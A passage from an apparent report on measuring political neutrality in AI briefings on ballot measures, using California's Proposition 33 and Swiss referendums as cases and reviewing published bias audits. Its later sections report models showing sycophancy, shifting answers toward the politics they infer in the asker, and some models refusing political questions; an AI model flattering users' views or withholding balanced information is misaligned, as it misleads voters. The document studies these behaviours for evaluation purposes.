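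The two sides get equal space only for their arguments, and the government writes the factual pages. In the booklet for the June 2026 vote on keeping the population below 10 million, the Bundesrat explained that exceeding the limit would eventually force Switzerland to end its free-movement agreement with the European Union, and that related treaties would lapse too. Voters need to know this, but it is also a powerful argument against the initiative, and it doesn't count toward the 2,500 characters the government gets for its arguments.

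Equal word counts also don't guarantee equal content. In the argument against Proposition 33, opponents made separate claims under their own headings about home values, affordable housing laws, protections for renters and more. Supporters spent much of their space on the housing crisis in general, including the state's budget deficit and the number of people leaving. Suppose a tester counts eight main claims against the measure and four for it. A briefing with four one-claim sentences per side could then cover the supporters' whole case but only half of the opponents'.

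### Space in proportion to evidence

Giving each side equal space can also produce false balance, in which a well-supported claim and a weak one are presented as if they deserved the same confidence. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this "both-sidesism" and warn that it can mislead people about how credible a view is. To avoid it, a tester can list the factual claims on each side, have someone review the research, and expect a briefing to give better-supported claims more space and state them with more confidence.

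Comparing explainers with this baseline would reveal errors that checking for equal space would miss. The California Association of Realtors told voters that the nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's estimates showed Proposition 33 "would increase rent for tenants," but the Analyst had predicted higher rents for some tenants and lower rents for others. An AI explainer that found the realtors' page in a web search could easily repeat their claim and attribute it to the Analyst, leaving out the predicted decreases.

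But reviewing the evidence takes judgement. Proposition 33 would have put homes under rent control only if cities changed their own laws, and the Analyst wrote that the size of the effects would depend on what cities did. The opponents cited an estimate from MIT researchers that "extreme rent control measures like this" cut home values by up to 25%. To use that figure, a reviewer would have to decide how closely the policies in the research resembled what California cities would adopt.

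Research also can't settle how much a voter should care about each effect. Even if everyone agreed that the measure would let some elderly tenants stay in their homes and leave fewer flats for newcomers, supporters and opponents could still disagree about which effect matters more. A tester who gave the effect on newcomers three times the space because more studies measured it would be taking a side on values.

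### Wording both campaigns accept

The campaigns for and against a measure know it well and have strong reason to object to slant against them, so a sentence that both accept is probably fair. Oregon produces its official explanations in roughly this way. For each measure, a committee of five people writes an impartial statement of up to 500 words. The measure's sponsors choose two members and the Secretary of State chooses two opponents, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Explanatory Statement Committees*. Those four then look for a neutral fifth member.

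After the committee files its draft, the Secretary of State holds a public hearing where anyone can suggest changes, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. Under the version in Justia's *2011 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2011), legislators also prepare a backup statement, which goes into the voters' pamphlet if the citizens' committee files nothing. Without the backup, a campaign that preferred no explanation could prevent one by refusing to agree.

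Joint committees still make mistakes. The case notes in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 251* include a 1990 ruling that a statement was not impartial because it singled out some things the measure would not do to a particular group. California's opponents made this kind of point when they wrote that Proposition 33 "has no protections for seniors, veterans, or the disabled." That is true, but the measure had no special provisions for anyone else either. A 2021 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have replaced the joint statement with separate arguments from supporters and opponents, moving the baseline closer to equal space. The joint committee was still in the statute in 2023.

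The two sides on Proposition 33 could probably have agreed on a basic description of it. SPUR's *CA Prop 33 Rent Control Rules* (2024) recommended a no vote, but supporters would find it hard to dispute its description of the measure as one that authorises cities and counties to enact or expand rent control. The two sides would have disagreed about how far the measure reached. Supporters wrote that it gave cities back a power they had until 1995, and "nothing more," while opponents wrote that it could effectively overturn more than 100 state housing laws. If each side could veto any sentence, the text would include little about the measure's reach, which voters would want to know about.

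Two seats are also few for a varied opposition. The opponents of Proposition 33 included landlords, carpenters and California YIMBY, which campaigns for more homebuilding. An objection that mattered to one of them might not have interested the others.

### Wording that readers on both sides rate as fair

The UK's Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, asks ordinary voters about the wording of referendum questions. Under its guidelines, a neutral question does not mislead voters or encourage them to look more favourably on one answer.

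In 2015, the government proposed to ask, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "yes" and "no". The Electoral Commission's research agency tested this question in five focus groups, 24 long interviews and 65 shorter ones, according to WiredGov's *Electoral Commission recommends change to EU Referendum question* (2015). People understood the question, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining and because "yes" meant keeping things as they were.

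The Commission did not think the question was significantly leading, but it recommended a change because people who wanted to leave might not accept the result as legitimate. The new question added "or leave the European Union" and replaced the yes and no answers with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union." The government accepted the change, as Democratic Audit's *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions* notes.

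The Commission had already considered the remain-or-leave wording in 2013. It found this version the most neutral of those it tested, but had not yet heard from likely campaigners about it, according to the advice in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th October 2013* (2013). It gave Parliament a choice between this and the yes-or-no version. Two years later, the Commission said campaigners' views had added something its earlier assessment lacked. Ordinary readers and campaigners notice different problems, so one group may accept a wording that the other objects to.

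A test of AI briefings should also look at each side's ratings separately. What UK Thinks' *What do you think of the new wording from the Electoral Commission* (2015) reports a Survation poll in which 40% approved of the new question, 12% disapproved and 44% did neither. Even with overall disapproval this low, there could be strong disapproval in one camp.

The bigger weakness is that readers judge only what they are shown and may not notice what is missing. This matters less for a one-sentence question than for a briefing of several hundred words. California already limits most rent increases to 5% plus inflation, up to a maximum of 10%. A briefing on Proposition 33 that left out this cap would help the yes side by making tenants seem less protected than they are, and many readers would not know enough to object.

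### The judgement of citizens who have studied the measure

One remedy is to give a random sample of citizens balanced materials, let them question experts and campaigners, and then ask them what a short briefing should contain. By then they would know about the rent cap, and most, unlike campaigners, would have no stake in the result. They could also weigh values as well as evidence, which a single reviewer could not.

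Such a panel is expensive and needs balanced materials before it starts. Whoever writes those materials has to decide what counts as neutral, just as the tester does. Review by several campaigns and experts helps, but it makes this baseline partly dependent on the others.

For a tester, the panel's views on which facts were most useful, or which claims did not hold up under questioning, would be a much better guide than its vote. If 65% of participants decided to vote no on Proposition 33, it would not follow that a neutral briefing should bring 65% of its readers to no, since a one-sided briefing might easily produce the same result. The 39.98% yes vote in the actual election can't replace a panel's judgement either, because many of those voters had seen far more advertising than analysis.

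### What to say about the economists

The six baselines differ most clearly on how to treat one claim about Proposition 33. Opponents wrote that economists and housing experts at Stanford and UC Berkeley expected the measure to worsen the housing crisis by reducing construction of affordable homes. Supporters replied that "academics and non-profits for hire" would say whatever landlords paid them to say. The table shows which treatment of the claim would probably count as neutral under each baseline.

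| Baseline | Treatment of the economists' claim |
|---|---|
| Official text | Predict fewer homes to rent, with lower rents for some tenants and higher rents for others. Do not mention economists. |
| Equal space | Report the claim in one sentence and the "for hire" reply in another of similar length. |
| Evidence | Explain what research has found, and that the effect depends on what cities do. Omit the reply unless someone documents the payments. |
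| Both campaigns accept | Say that opponents cite economists and that supporters question their independence, or omit the subject. |
| Readers rate as fair | Use whichever version yes and no voters both rate well, perhaps one that names who makes each claim. |
| Citizens who have studied the measure | Give the claim as much room as participants thought it deserved after questioning economists. |

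Giving both sides equal space is the worst baseline here. The supporters' reply is about the economists' motives, not their prediction, so printing the two side by side makes the disagreement look more even than it is. The opponents' claim also needs checking. They named no particular study, and the Analyst did not mention construction. The Analyst expected fewer rental homes partly because some landlords would sell to people who planned to live in them.

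A reasonable briefing might first report the Analyst's mixed prediction on rents, then add that opponents cite economists who expect less building, and explain that much would depend on local decisions. It should also give the supporters' best argument, that building takes time and tenants need protection in the meantime. The Yes campaign might still complain about the mention of economists. A tester who required both campaigns' consent would have to remove that mention, which would leave readers somewhat less informed.

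### Current law as a hidden reference point

Briefings usually describe a measure as a change from current law, and they have to, because a no vote keeps that law. But this makes current law look natural and the proposal look as if it needs special justification. Proposition 33 would have expanded local power over rents compared with 2024 law, but it could also be described as restoring the power local governments had in 1994. Both descriptions are accurate, but "restore" sounds less risky than "expand".

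Even a bare fact about the present can seem like an endorsement. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is asked how much should be spent on schools and answers with the current share of the budget. Some readers would take that figure as a recommendation.

Leaving current law out would be worse. The Electoral Commission's 2013 work on the EU question was partly meant to prevent confusion about whether the UK was already a member. The word "remain" made clear that it was, and adding "leave" gave the alternative the same prominence. The California Secretary of State (2024) similarly paired the two outcomes in its short guide to Proposition 33, explaining that a yes vote meant state law would not limit the kinds of rent control cities could have, and a no vote meant it would continue to limit them.

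The Analyst's list of effects covered only what would happen if the measure passed. Rents and the supply of homes would also have kept changing after a no vote, and the statewide cap on rent increases expires in 2030. A briefing that predicts consequences only for a yes vote makes it look as if a no vote has none. One way to fix this is to require briefings to forecast both outcomes over the same number of years, or to say plainly that nobody has made such a forecast.

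### Measures that split the parties

Proposition 33 also shows the risk of using party politics as a shortcut to a neutral baseline. The California Democratic Party supported the measure, but Toni Atkins, a former Democratic leader of the state Senate, and Buffy Wicks, a Democratic member of the Assembly, opposed it, as did the Chamber of Commerce. It got only 40% of the vote in a state where Democrats hold every statewide office, so many Democratic voters must have voted no.

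A left-leaning model could therefore favour either side of this measure. It might adopt the language of tenants' groups or of Democrats who want more homebuilding. A test that counted Democratic and Republican talking points could miss the slant in either briefing.

The same applies to recruiting readers to rate the text. A panel of half Democrats and half Republicans might contain many more opponents of Proposition 33 than supporters. For most ballot measures, it makes more sense to recruit people by how they expect to vote on the measure and to record their party separately.

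### Is a fixed procedure neutral enough?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others, and argue that no baseline can be completely neutral, for four reasons. A commitment to neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance. Moderate views are political positions too, so a centrist baseline is not neutral either. Doing nothing helps whichever side is stronger. Finally, nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and people's intentions are hidden.

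They also argue that language models learn from biased text and human feedback, and that their answers vary by chance. A model that was neutral on average could therefore still give a particular voter a slanted briefing.

For ballot measures, the point about the centre is fairly weak, because a yes-or-no vote has no moderate option and a briefing does not have to take a position. The point about doing nothing is much stronger, because if a chatbot refused to discuss Proposition 33, the voter would have to rely on the campaigns for information. CalMatters (2024) noted that landlord groups tend to have a lot of money, and the state's list of large contributions includes two $4 million payments from a California Apartment Association committee within three days.

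The point about verification seems too pessimistic. A tester can count the arguments in a briefing or measure its effect on readers without knowing what the developer intended. These measurements have errors, but more data can reduce some of them.

In any case, Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up. Neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four concern a single answer:

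- Refusal means declining to answer. It is safe and clear but gives the voter nothing.
- Avoidance means offering related information without answering the question directly.
- Reasonable pluralism means presenting all the reasonable viewpoints, though someone has to decide which are reasonable.
- Output transparency means giving a possibly biased answer with a label that describes the bias.

Three neutrality techniques apply to a whole system. Uniform neutrality gives everyone similar answers, whatever information the system has about them. Reflective neutrality mirrors each user's bias. System transparency means publishing the system's known leanings, perhaps as a "political nutrition label." The last technique, neutrality through diversity, depends on users having many systems with different biases to compare or choose from.

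For an AI explainer, a mix of reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality seems best. Reflective neutrality would give supporters of Proposition 33 a supportive briefing and opponents a critical one, which is close to what people fear from chatbots. Uniform neutrality is practical to test because testers can compare a model's answers to different users without needing a neutral text. But a model that gave everybody the No campaign's case would pass this test, so it can't be the only check.

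Fisher and colleagues also applied their categories to several now-old models. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched human judgement in about 75% of a small sample. The categories record whether an answer contains several views, so a briefing with four arguments for a school bond and half a sentence against could count as pluralist.

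One could still argue that a briefing is neutral enough if it follows rules that were the same for both sides and set before anyone saw the text. Fisher and colleagues allow that some limited forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them, and they credit fixed rules with being transparent and reproducible. But they worry that such rules are rigid and can contain their designers' biases. As an alternative, they describe combining many people's preferences, which is more flexible but can favour the majority.

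Fixed rules have several advantages. People who disagree about rent control can agree on a word limit before they know whom it will help. A company can't quietly adjust a published rule to improve its own score. And a rule that happens to help the no side on one measure may help the yes side on the next.

Some advantages do not even out this way, however. A rule that requires forecasts only for a yes vote burdens the yes side every time. In Switzerland, the government writes the factual pages whatever the subject. Complaints about results have also improved the procedures. Swiss committees got equal space after years of objections, and campaigners' views helped persuade the Electoral Commission to back a different question. Neither change would have happened if the rules had been beyond criticism because they were fixed.

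A fixed procedure is good enough for comparing two AI explainers, or one explainer before and after an update, if the tester publishes it in advance. But a tester who calls a briefing neutral still has to say by what standard. To make a stronger claim, the tester should score the same briefings against at least one other baseline and report any whose lean changes direction. Some briefings will lean the same way whichever baseline is used. For example, a briefing on Proposition 33 that never mentioned that some tenants would pay lower rent would probably lean towards no by all six baselines.

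## What existing audits of political bias measure

Researchers and AI companies have published many audits of political bias, and most work in one of three ways. Some give a model a questionnaire or a mock vote and compare its answers with those of parties or voters. Others change what the model is told about the person asking and measure how much its answers change. AI companies mainly send the model requests from opposing political sides and check whether it responds equally well to both.

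A test of ballot measure briefings can reuse methods from the audits described here, although none of them scored such briefings. One of the audits found a lean that a test based on parties would miss.

### The left-of-centre finding

In a questionnaire audit, a researcher gives a model political statements and tells it to pick one of a few permitted answers to each. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 such statements, including "The freer the market, the freer the people." Each answer moves the score left or right, and the researcher reports the average as the model's political position.

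For several years these audits kept finding that chatbots leaned left. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, traces the result from Liu and colleagues' 2022 work on GPT-2, an early language model, to Hartmann and colleagues' 2023 finding that ChatGPT was pro-environmental and left-libertarian. Rozado found the same lean in a 2024 study of 24 models. Models start out near the centre and probably acquire the lean in the later stages of training, when developers teach them to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly.

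Critics have mostly focused on the questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's Political Compass result can change substantially with the prompt. Ceron and colleagues found that models lean left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order, a difference that a single average hides. By contrast, Sakhawat and colleagues found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores, while phrasing explained under 2%. Comparisons between models are therefore probably more reliable than estimates of any one model's position.

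The Political Compass Test is also unbalanced. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified agreement as the right-wing answer for 36 of its statements and the left-wing answer for only 20. A model that tended to agree with everything would score slightly to the right. All six models they tested scored on the left, so this imbalance can't explain those scores.

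Even a reliable questionnaire would reveal little about a model's briefings. A one-word agreement with the statement about free markets doesn't show whether the model would describe Proposition 33 as the measure's opponents did or give the tenants' case in full.

### From a questionnaire to actual referendums

Barmettler tested whether a model's answers to general political questions predict how it would vote on real measures. Switzerland is a good place to test this because its voters decide federal measures up to four times a year, the government explains each one in the red booklet, and the parties publish recommendations that can be compared with a model's votes.

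The questionnaire came from Smartvote, an online tool that matches Swiss voters with candidates. It has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler dropped eight questions about dividing a budget, put the rest to 72 models, and kept the 66 that answered enough of them. Barmettler compared these models with 184 members of the National Council, the larger house of parliament, who had filled in the same questionnaire before the 2023 election.

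The four permitted answers count as 100 for yes, 75 for rather yes, 25 for rather no and 0 for no. To measure agreement between a model and a party, Barmettler squared the difference between their answers to each question and averaged the squares:

Agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference ÷ 100²)

If a model answers "yes" and a party answers "rather yes", the difference is 25 and their agreement on that question is about 94. Agreement drops to about 44 if the party answers "rather no", and to zero if it answers "no".

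All 66 models fell in a narrow area to the left of the parliamentary average. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably, nor did open and closed ones. The leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3%) than politicians from the same party did (88.6%).

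Barmettler then put 48 federal votes from March 2021 to March 2026 to nine leading models, each from a different developer. Each query contained the title and date of the vote, text from the official booklet, and an instruction to answer only yes or no. Barmettler ran every vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and at three lengths: the summary alone, the summary with background, and the full text with both sides' arguments. This produced 5,094 responses.

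The main results use the German summaries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of these, which left eight models. It refused only 13% of the time when it had the full German text.

The models agreed with left-wing parties much less on the referendums than on Smartvote. Agreement fell by 37 percentage points for the Social Democrats and 33 for the Greens, but by only 6 for the FDP, a centre-right party. The models were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points closer to the Centre on the referendums. Five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre on the referendums. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and was closest to the Green Liberals on both tests.

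Barmettler summarised the change with a correlation between a party's left–right position and a model's agreement with it. A value of −1 would mean that agreement falls steadily from left to right. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums. None of the eight referendum correlations was significant alone, as one would expect if agreement peaks in the middle. The difference between Smartvote and the referendums had a p-value of 0.008, the lowest this statistical test can produce with eight models.

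Some of the drop in agreement comes from allowing two answers instead of four, so Barmettler puts little weight on its size. But collapsing the Smartvote answers to yes or no did not reverse the order of the parties. A model's Smartvote position also did not predict which parties it would vote with. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the result makes the questionnaire a risky substitute for testing models on actual measures.

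### Models that nearly always vote no

One explanation for the shift is that a model rejects more proposals once it sees the details. Left-wing parties recommend yes more often because they want more change, so such a model will agree with them less often without becoming more conservative.

Two models behaved this way. Of the 48 measures, xAI's Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 and Mistral Large voted yes on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the measures where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where yes was the conservative choice. For Mistral the figures were 78% and 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other six models voted yes about half the time.

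Barmettler describes this as aversion to change, but it could also be a tendency to answer no, since a yes vote in these referendums nearly always meant adopting something new. To separate the two, a tester could offer "adopt the proposal" and "keep the current law" as the answers, as British officials did when they replaced yes and no with remain and leave. A model biased against change would still choose the current law.

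This is the study's most useful result for ballot measures. A tester who checked only how much Grok agreed with parties would have found a fairly centrist model and missed that it opposed nearly everything.

Still, a model's votes do not show whether its briefings are neutral. Grok might reject a school bond when forced to choose but describe it fairly when asked to explain it. Its share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% when it had the full booklet, though this reflects only seven changed votes. The extra text did not move the other models in any consistent direction. Testing whether a model that votes no also writes briefings that favour no would require collecting votes and briefings from the same model on the same measures.

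### The same measure in four languages

Some models changed their vote when Barmettler changed the language. The table gives the share of measures on which each model answered the same way in all four languages, along with its share of yes votes in each. Command A comes from the Canadian company Cohere, and Qwen and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies.

| Model | Same answer in all four | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
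|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

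Mistral's 82% in Romansh is less striking because the model refused 42% of those queries, and counting the refusals as no votes would lower the figure to about 48%. Llama's 94% in Italian is harder to dismiss. The changes did not follow the real voting differences between German- and French-speaking Switzerland, so the models were probably not imitating local opinion.

Averages can hide this problem. Qwen's share of yes votes stayed between 45% and 52%, yet it changed its answer on about one measure in six. Testers should therefore compare English and Spanish briefings measure by measure. De la Fuente and colleagues found more factual errors in Spanish answers about how to vote, but did not check whether the answers also differed in political lean.

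### Did the models remember the results?

GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 measures, including 92% of the close ones, where the winning side had 55% or less. A model that judged each measure on its merits would be unlikely to match a divided electorate that often. GPT-5.4's training data probably included news coverage of most of these votes, and each query gave the measure's title and date, so the model could easily have recalled the result.

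Barmettler checked for this by comparing votes held before and after each model's release. Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, while Llama matched 75% and 62.5%. But each of these models had only eight later votes, so a single vote shifts the later figure by 12.5 percentage points. GPT-5.4, which had the most suspicious score, is much newer and had few later votes, if any, so the check provides almost no evidence about it.

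Barmettler also argues that memory could not explain the shift towards the centre, because knowing who won does not determine which party a model agrees with. This doesn't seem enough to rule memory out, because the centre parties are usually on the winning side of Swiss votes, so a model that repeated the results would look centrist. Memory can't explain the whole shift, however. Grok matched the majority only 60% of the time, and a model that only recalled results would not change its answer between German and Italian, as Llama often did.

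Briefings can have the same problem, though it is harder to see. A model that has read about Proposition 33's defeat might treat the arguments against it as stronger. Testing measures that voters have not yet decided avoids this. Invented measures, such as the school bond, also avoid it, but they lack the campaign material that an explainer would find for a real measure.

### What the model infers about the person asking

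All the audits so far treat the answers as a property of the model. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the answers also depend on the model's inferences about who is asking. Researchers had documented sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the views it infers the user holds, well before anyone connected it to political questionnaires.

In April 2026, researchers gave three questionnaires to six models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Two were the Political Compass Test and a 25-question quiz from Pew Research Center. The third consisted of 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, for which the researchers knew how Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents had answered.

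For each Pew survey question, they used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the model's answer was from each party's answers. This is the average number of places along the scale that one group's answers would have to move to match the other's, divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a question has four answers from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", and the model picks "strongly favour". If Democrats split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% across the four, their answers would have to move 0.75 places on average to match the model's. If Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, their answers would have to move 2 places. Dividing by the maximum of 3 gives distances of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.67 for Republicans, so the model is closer to Democrats.

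When the models had no information about the asker, each was closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of the questions. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the share was 70% to 77%.

Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated those 500 questions, along with the other two questionnaires, after adding a sentence about the asker. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 points, depending on the model, to between 14% and 43%. Five of the six models also moved right of centre on the Political Compass Test. The matching sentence for a progressive Democrat raised the share only to between 85% and 93%.

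The conservative sentence had about eight times the effect of the progressive one, measured by average Wasserstein distance. The ratio depends a lot on the measure and is smaller in the raw shares, where answers already close to Democrats' have little room to move further left. But the conservative sentence had the larger effect in all six models. Repeating the questions up to four times gave almost the same results, so chance variation between answers does not explain the difference. The full experiment produced 30,990 responses, not counting these repeats.

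### Does the auditor cause the lean?

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the usual left-wing result is partly sycophancy. When they asked models to describe the person behind a question with no introduction, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format. They also asked which answer this person wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a stated progressive and 19% for a stated conservative.

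The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker. The models rated the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on average, close to the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). When a model reports that a moderate pollster wants to hear the Democratic answer, it may be reporting the answer it would itself give as correct.

A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Introducing the asker as "an ordinary American answering a survey" moved the answers away from Democrats by only 0.035 on the Wasserstein scale, and introducing a retiree had a similar effect. Introducing the conservative Republican moved them by 0.47 on the same questions. If the models leaned left to please an academic, they should have moved well to the right for the ordinary American and the retiree too. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that they have not shown the lean would disappear under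 a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone can write a fully neutral one.

The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel would expect a model with firm views to resist, but the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right, so they think this explains only part of the effect. With six models, that pattern is suggestive at best.

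Whatever the mechanism, one set of answers to one anonymous tester is not enough. Voters who ask about Proposition 33 may not mention a party, but they might well say that their rent has just gone up or that they own a small apartment building. To check what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality, a tester can add such details to an otherwise identical request and see whether the briefing gains arguments for one side. Briefings may not shift as much as the questionnaire answers did, because a model can give both sides in several hundred words but not when it has to choose one letter.

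### Anthropic's paired prompts

AI companies have moved away from multiple-choice questions because few people ask chatbots such questions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of prompts on the same issue, one from each side. One prompt might be a request for a persuasive essay defending the Democratic approach to healthcare, and the other a request for an essay defending the Republican approach.

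Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. A model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read both answers in each pair and applied three criteria:

- Even-handedness, the main score, compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
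- Opposing perspectives records whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance through a caveat or a counterargument.
- Refusals records whether the model declined the task.

The even-handedness scores in November 2025 were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic treated the top four as about equal. Opus 4.1 scored highest for opposing perspectives, at 46%, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

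Later Claude models have scored slightly higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

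The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind the 99% figure in the pages it checked. It ran its own 36 pairs through two of the Claude models, and a grader from another company judged 34 to 36 of them even-handed. These results are consistent with a high score but can't confirm 99%, since a model with a true rate of 92% would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 36. If the 99% figure is right, scores are so close to the maximum that the test can barely distinguish new Claude models from one another.

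A model could do well on the main score and still give voters a lopsided explanation of a ballot measure. It might write equally good essays for and against rent control, yet list five drawbacks and one benefit when asked what Proposition 33 does. The published percentages also don't separate the uneven pairs that favoured the left from those that favoured the right, so a poor score wouldn't show which side the model favoured.

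The score for opposing perspectives is more relevant to briefings because it rates individual answers. Most of the models tested mentioned the other side in fewer than half of their answers. Leaving it out may be fine in a persuasive essay, where the user has asked for one side, but it would be a serious failure in a briefing. Even a high score would not be enough to show that a briefing is neutral, since a single caveat could satisfy the criterion.

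Anthropic lists several limits of its test. The topics were mostly American, every topic counted equally whether or not voters cared about it, and each conversation was one short request and one answer. Results could also vary from run to run. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic found that these instructions can change even-handedness appreciably, so GPT-5's score of 89% may not describe what ChatGPT users saw.

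### OpenAI's five slants and five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country is "being invaded".

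A model grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, by looking for five faults that OpenAI calls axes:

- User invalidation means dismissing the user's view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation means repeating and strengthening the slant of the request.
- Personal political expression means giving political opinions as the model's own.
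- Asymmetric coverage means stressing one legitimate view or omitting others when the user did not ask for one side.
- Political refusal means declining a political question without good reason.

OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in the GPT-5 models. The reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero either, so a low score is hard to interpret without knowing what those examples scored.

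Charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. Emotional language might bring out a leftward tendency in the models, but some of the difference could come from the wording, since the prompts differed in more than their political slant. In the immigration example, the liberal user attacks an existing policy, while the conservative user asks why the country does not adopt a new one.

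The result appears to conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel, who found that a conservative asker moved the answers more, but the two tests measured different things. OpenAI scored the faults in free-form answers to emotional questions, while Törnberg and Schimmel recorded which party's survey answers a model's answers matched. A model that already picks most of the Democratic answers has little room to move left on a survey, but its free-form answers can still become more one-sided.

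OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes recipes, homework and code, so the rate among political answers must be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that about 0.51% of American Claude conversations in one week concerned elections or voting. If election answers made up a similar share of ChatGPT responses and included all the biased ones, 0.01% of the total would be about 2% of election answers, which is still fairly low but roughly 200 times the overall figure.

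Of all these measures, the asymmetric coverage axis, applied to neutral prompts, comes closest to testing briefings. OpenAI notes that its detailed work covered only American English, although it says early results suggest that the same axes apply elsewhere. It also notes that the work left out answers that use web search, which is how a chatbot would learn about most new ballot measures.

### Companies grading their own models

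Anthropic and OpenAI each designed their own test, ran it on their own models and used one of those models as the main grader. Each company therefore decided both what counts as bias and how much there was. Even without any cheating, such a test could miss some bias, because a company that trains a model to avoid certain faults will naturally test for those faults, and a grader trained on similar principles may overlook the same things as the tested model.

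Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to let others check its work. It published the prompts and the grader's instructions. Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, which counts against crude favouritism. Anthropic also reran part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader and got broadly similar results. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one disagreement between the graders, over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. OpenAI's post includes only simplified grader instructions and a few example prompts, so an outsider would have to rebuild much of the test.

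### What to change for ballot measures

A test of briefings should start with the plain request a voter is likely to make, such as "Explain Proposition 33." OpenAI says that neutral and mildly slanted prompts resemble typical use. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, but that people were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding when they asked about ballot measures and judicial races. A good set of requests would therefore include one from an undecided voter who wants help choosing, and versions from people who mention a stake in the result or already favour a side.

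Paired prompts are still useful for comparing the answers that supporters and opponents get, but they can't replace a check of the neutral briefing, which has to present both cases in one text. A tester has to compare the two cases within that text, including their order and how much detail each gets. Unlike two separate essays, the two cases also share a description of the measure. Writing there that the measure "restores" local power over rents helps one side before either argument begins.

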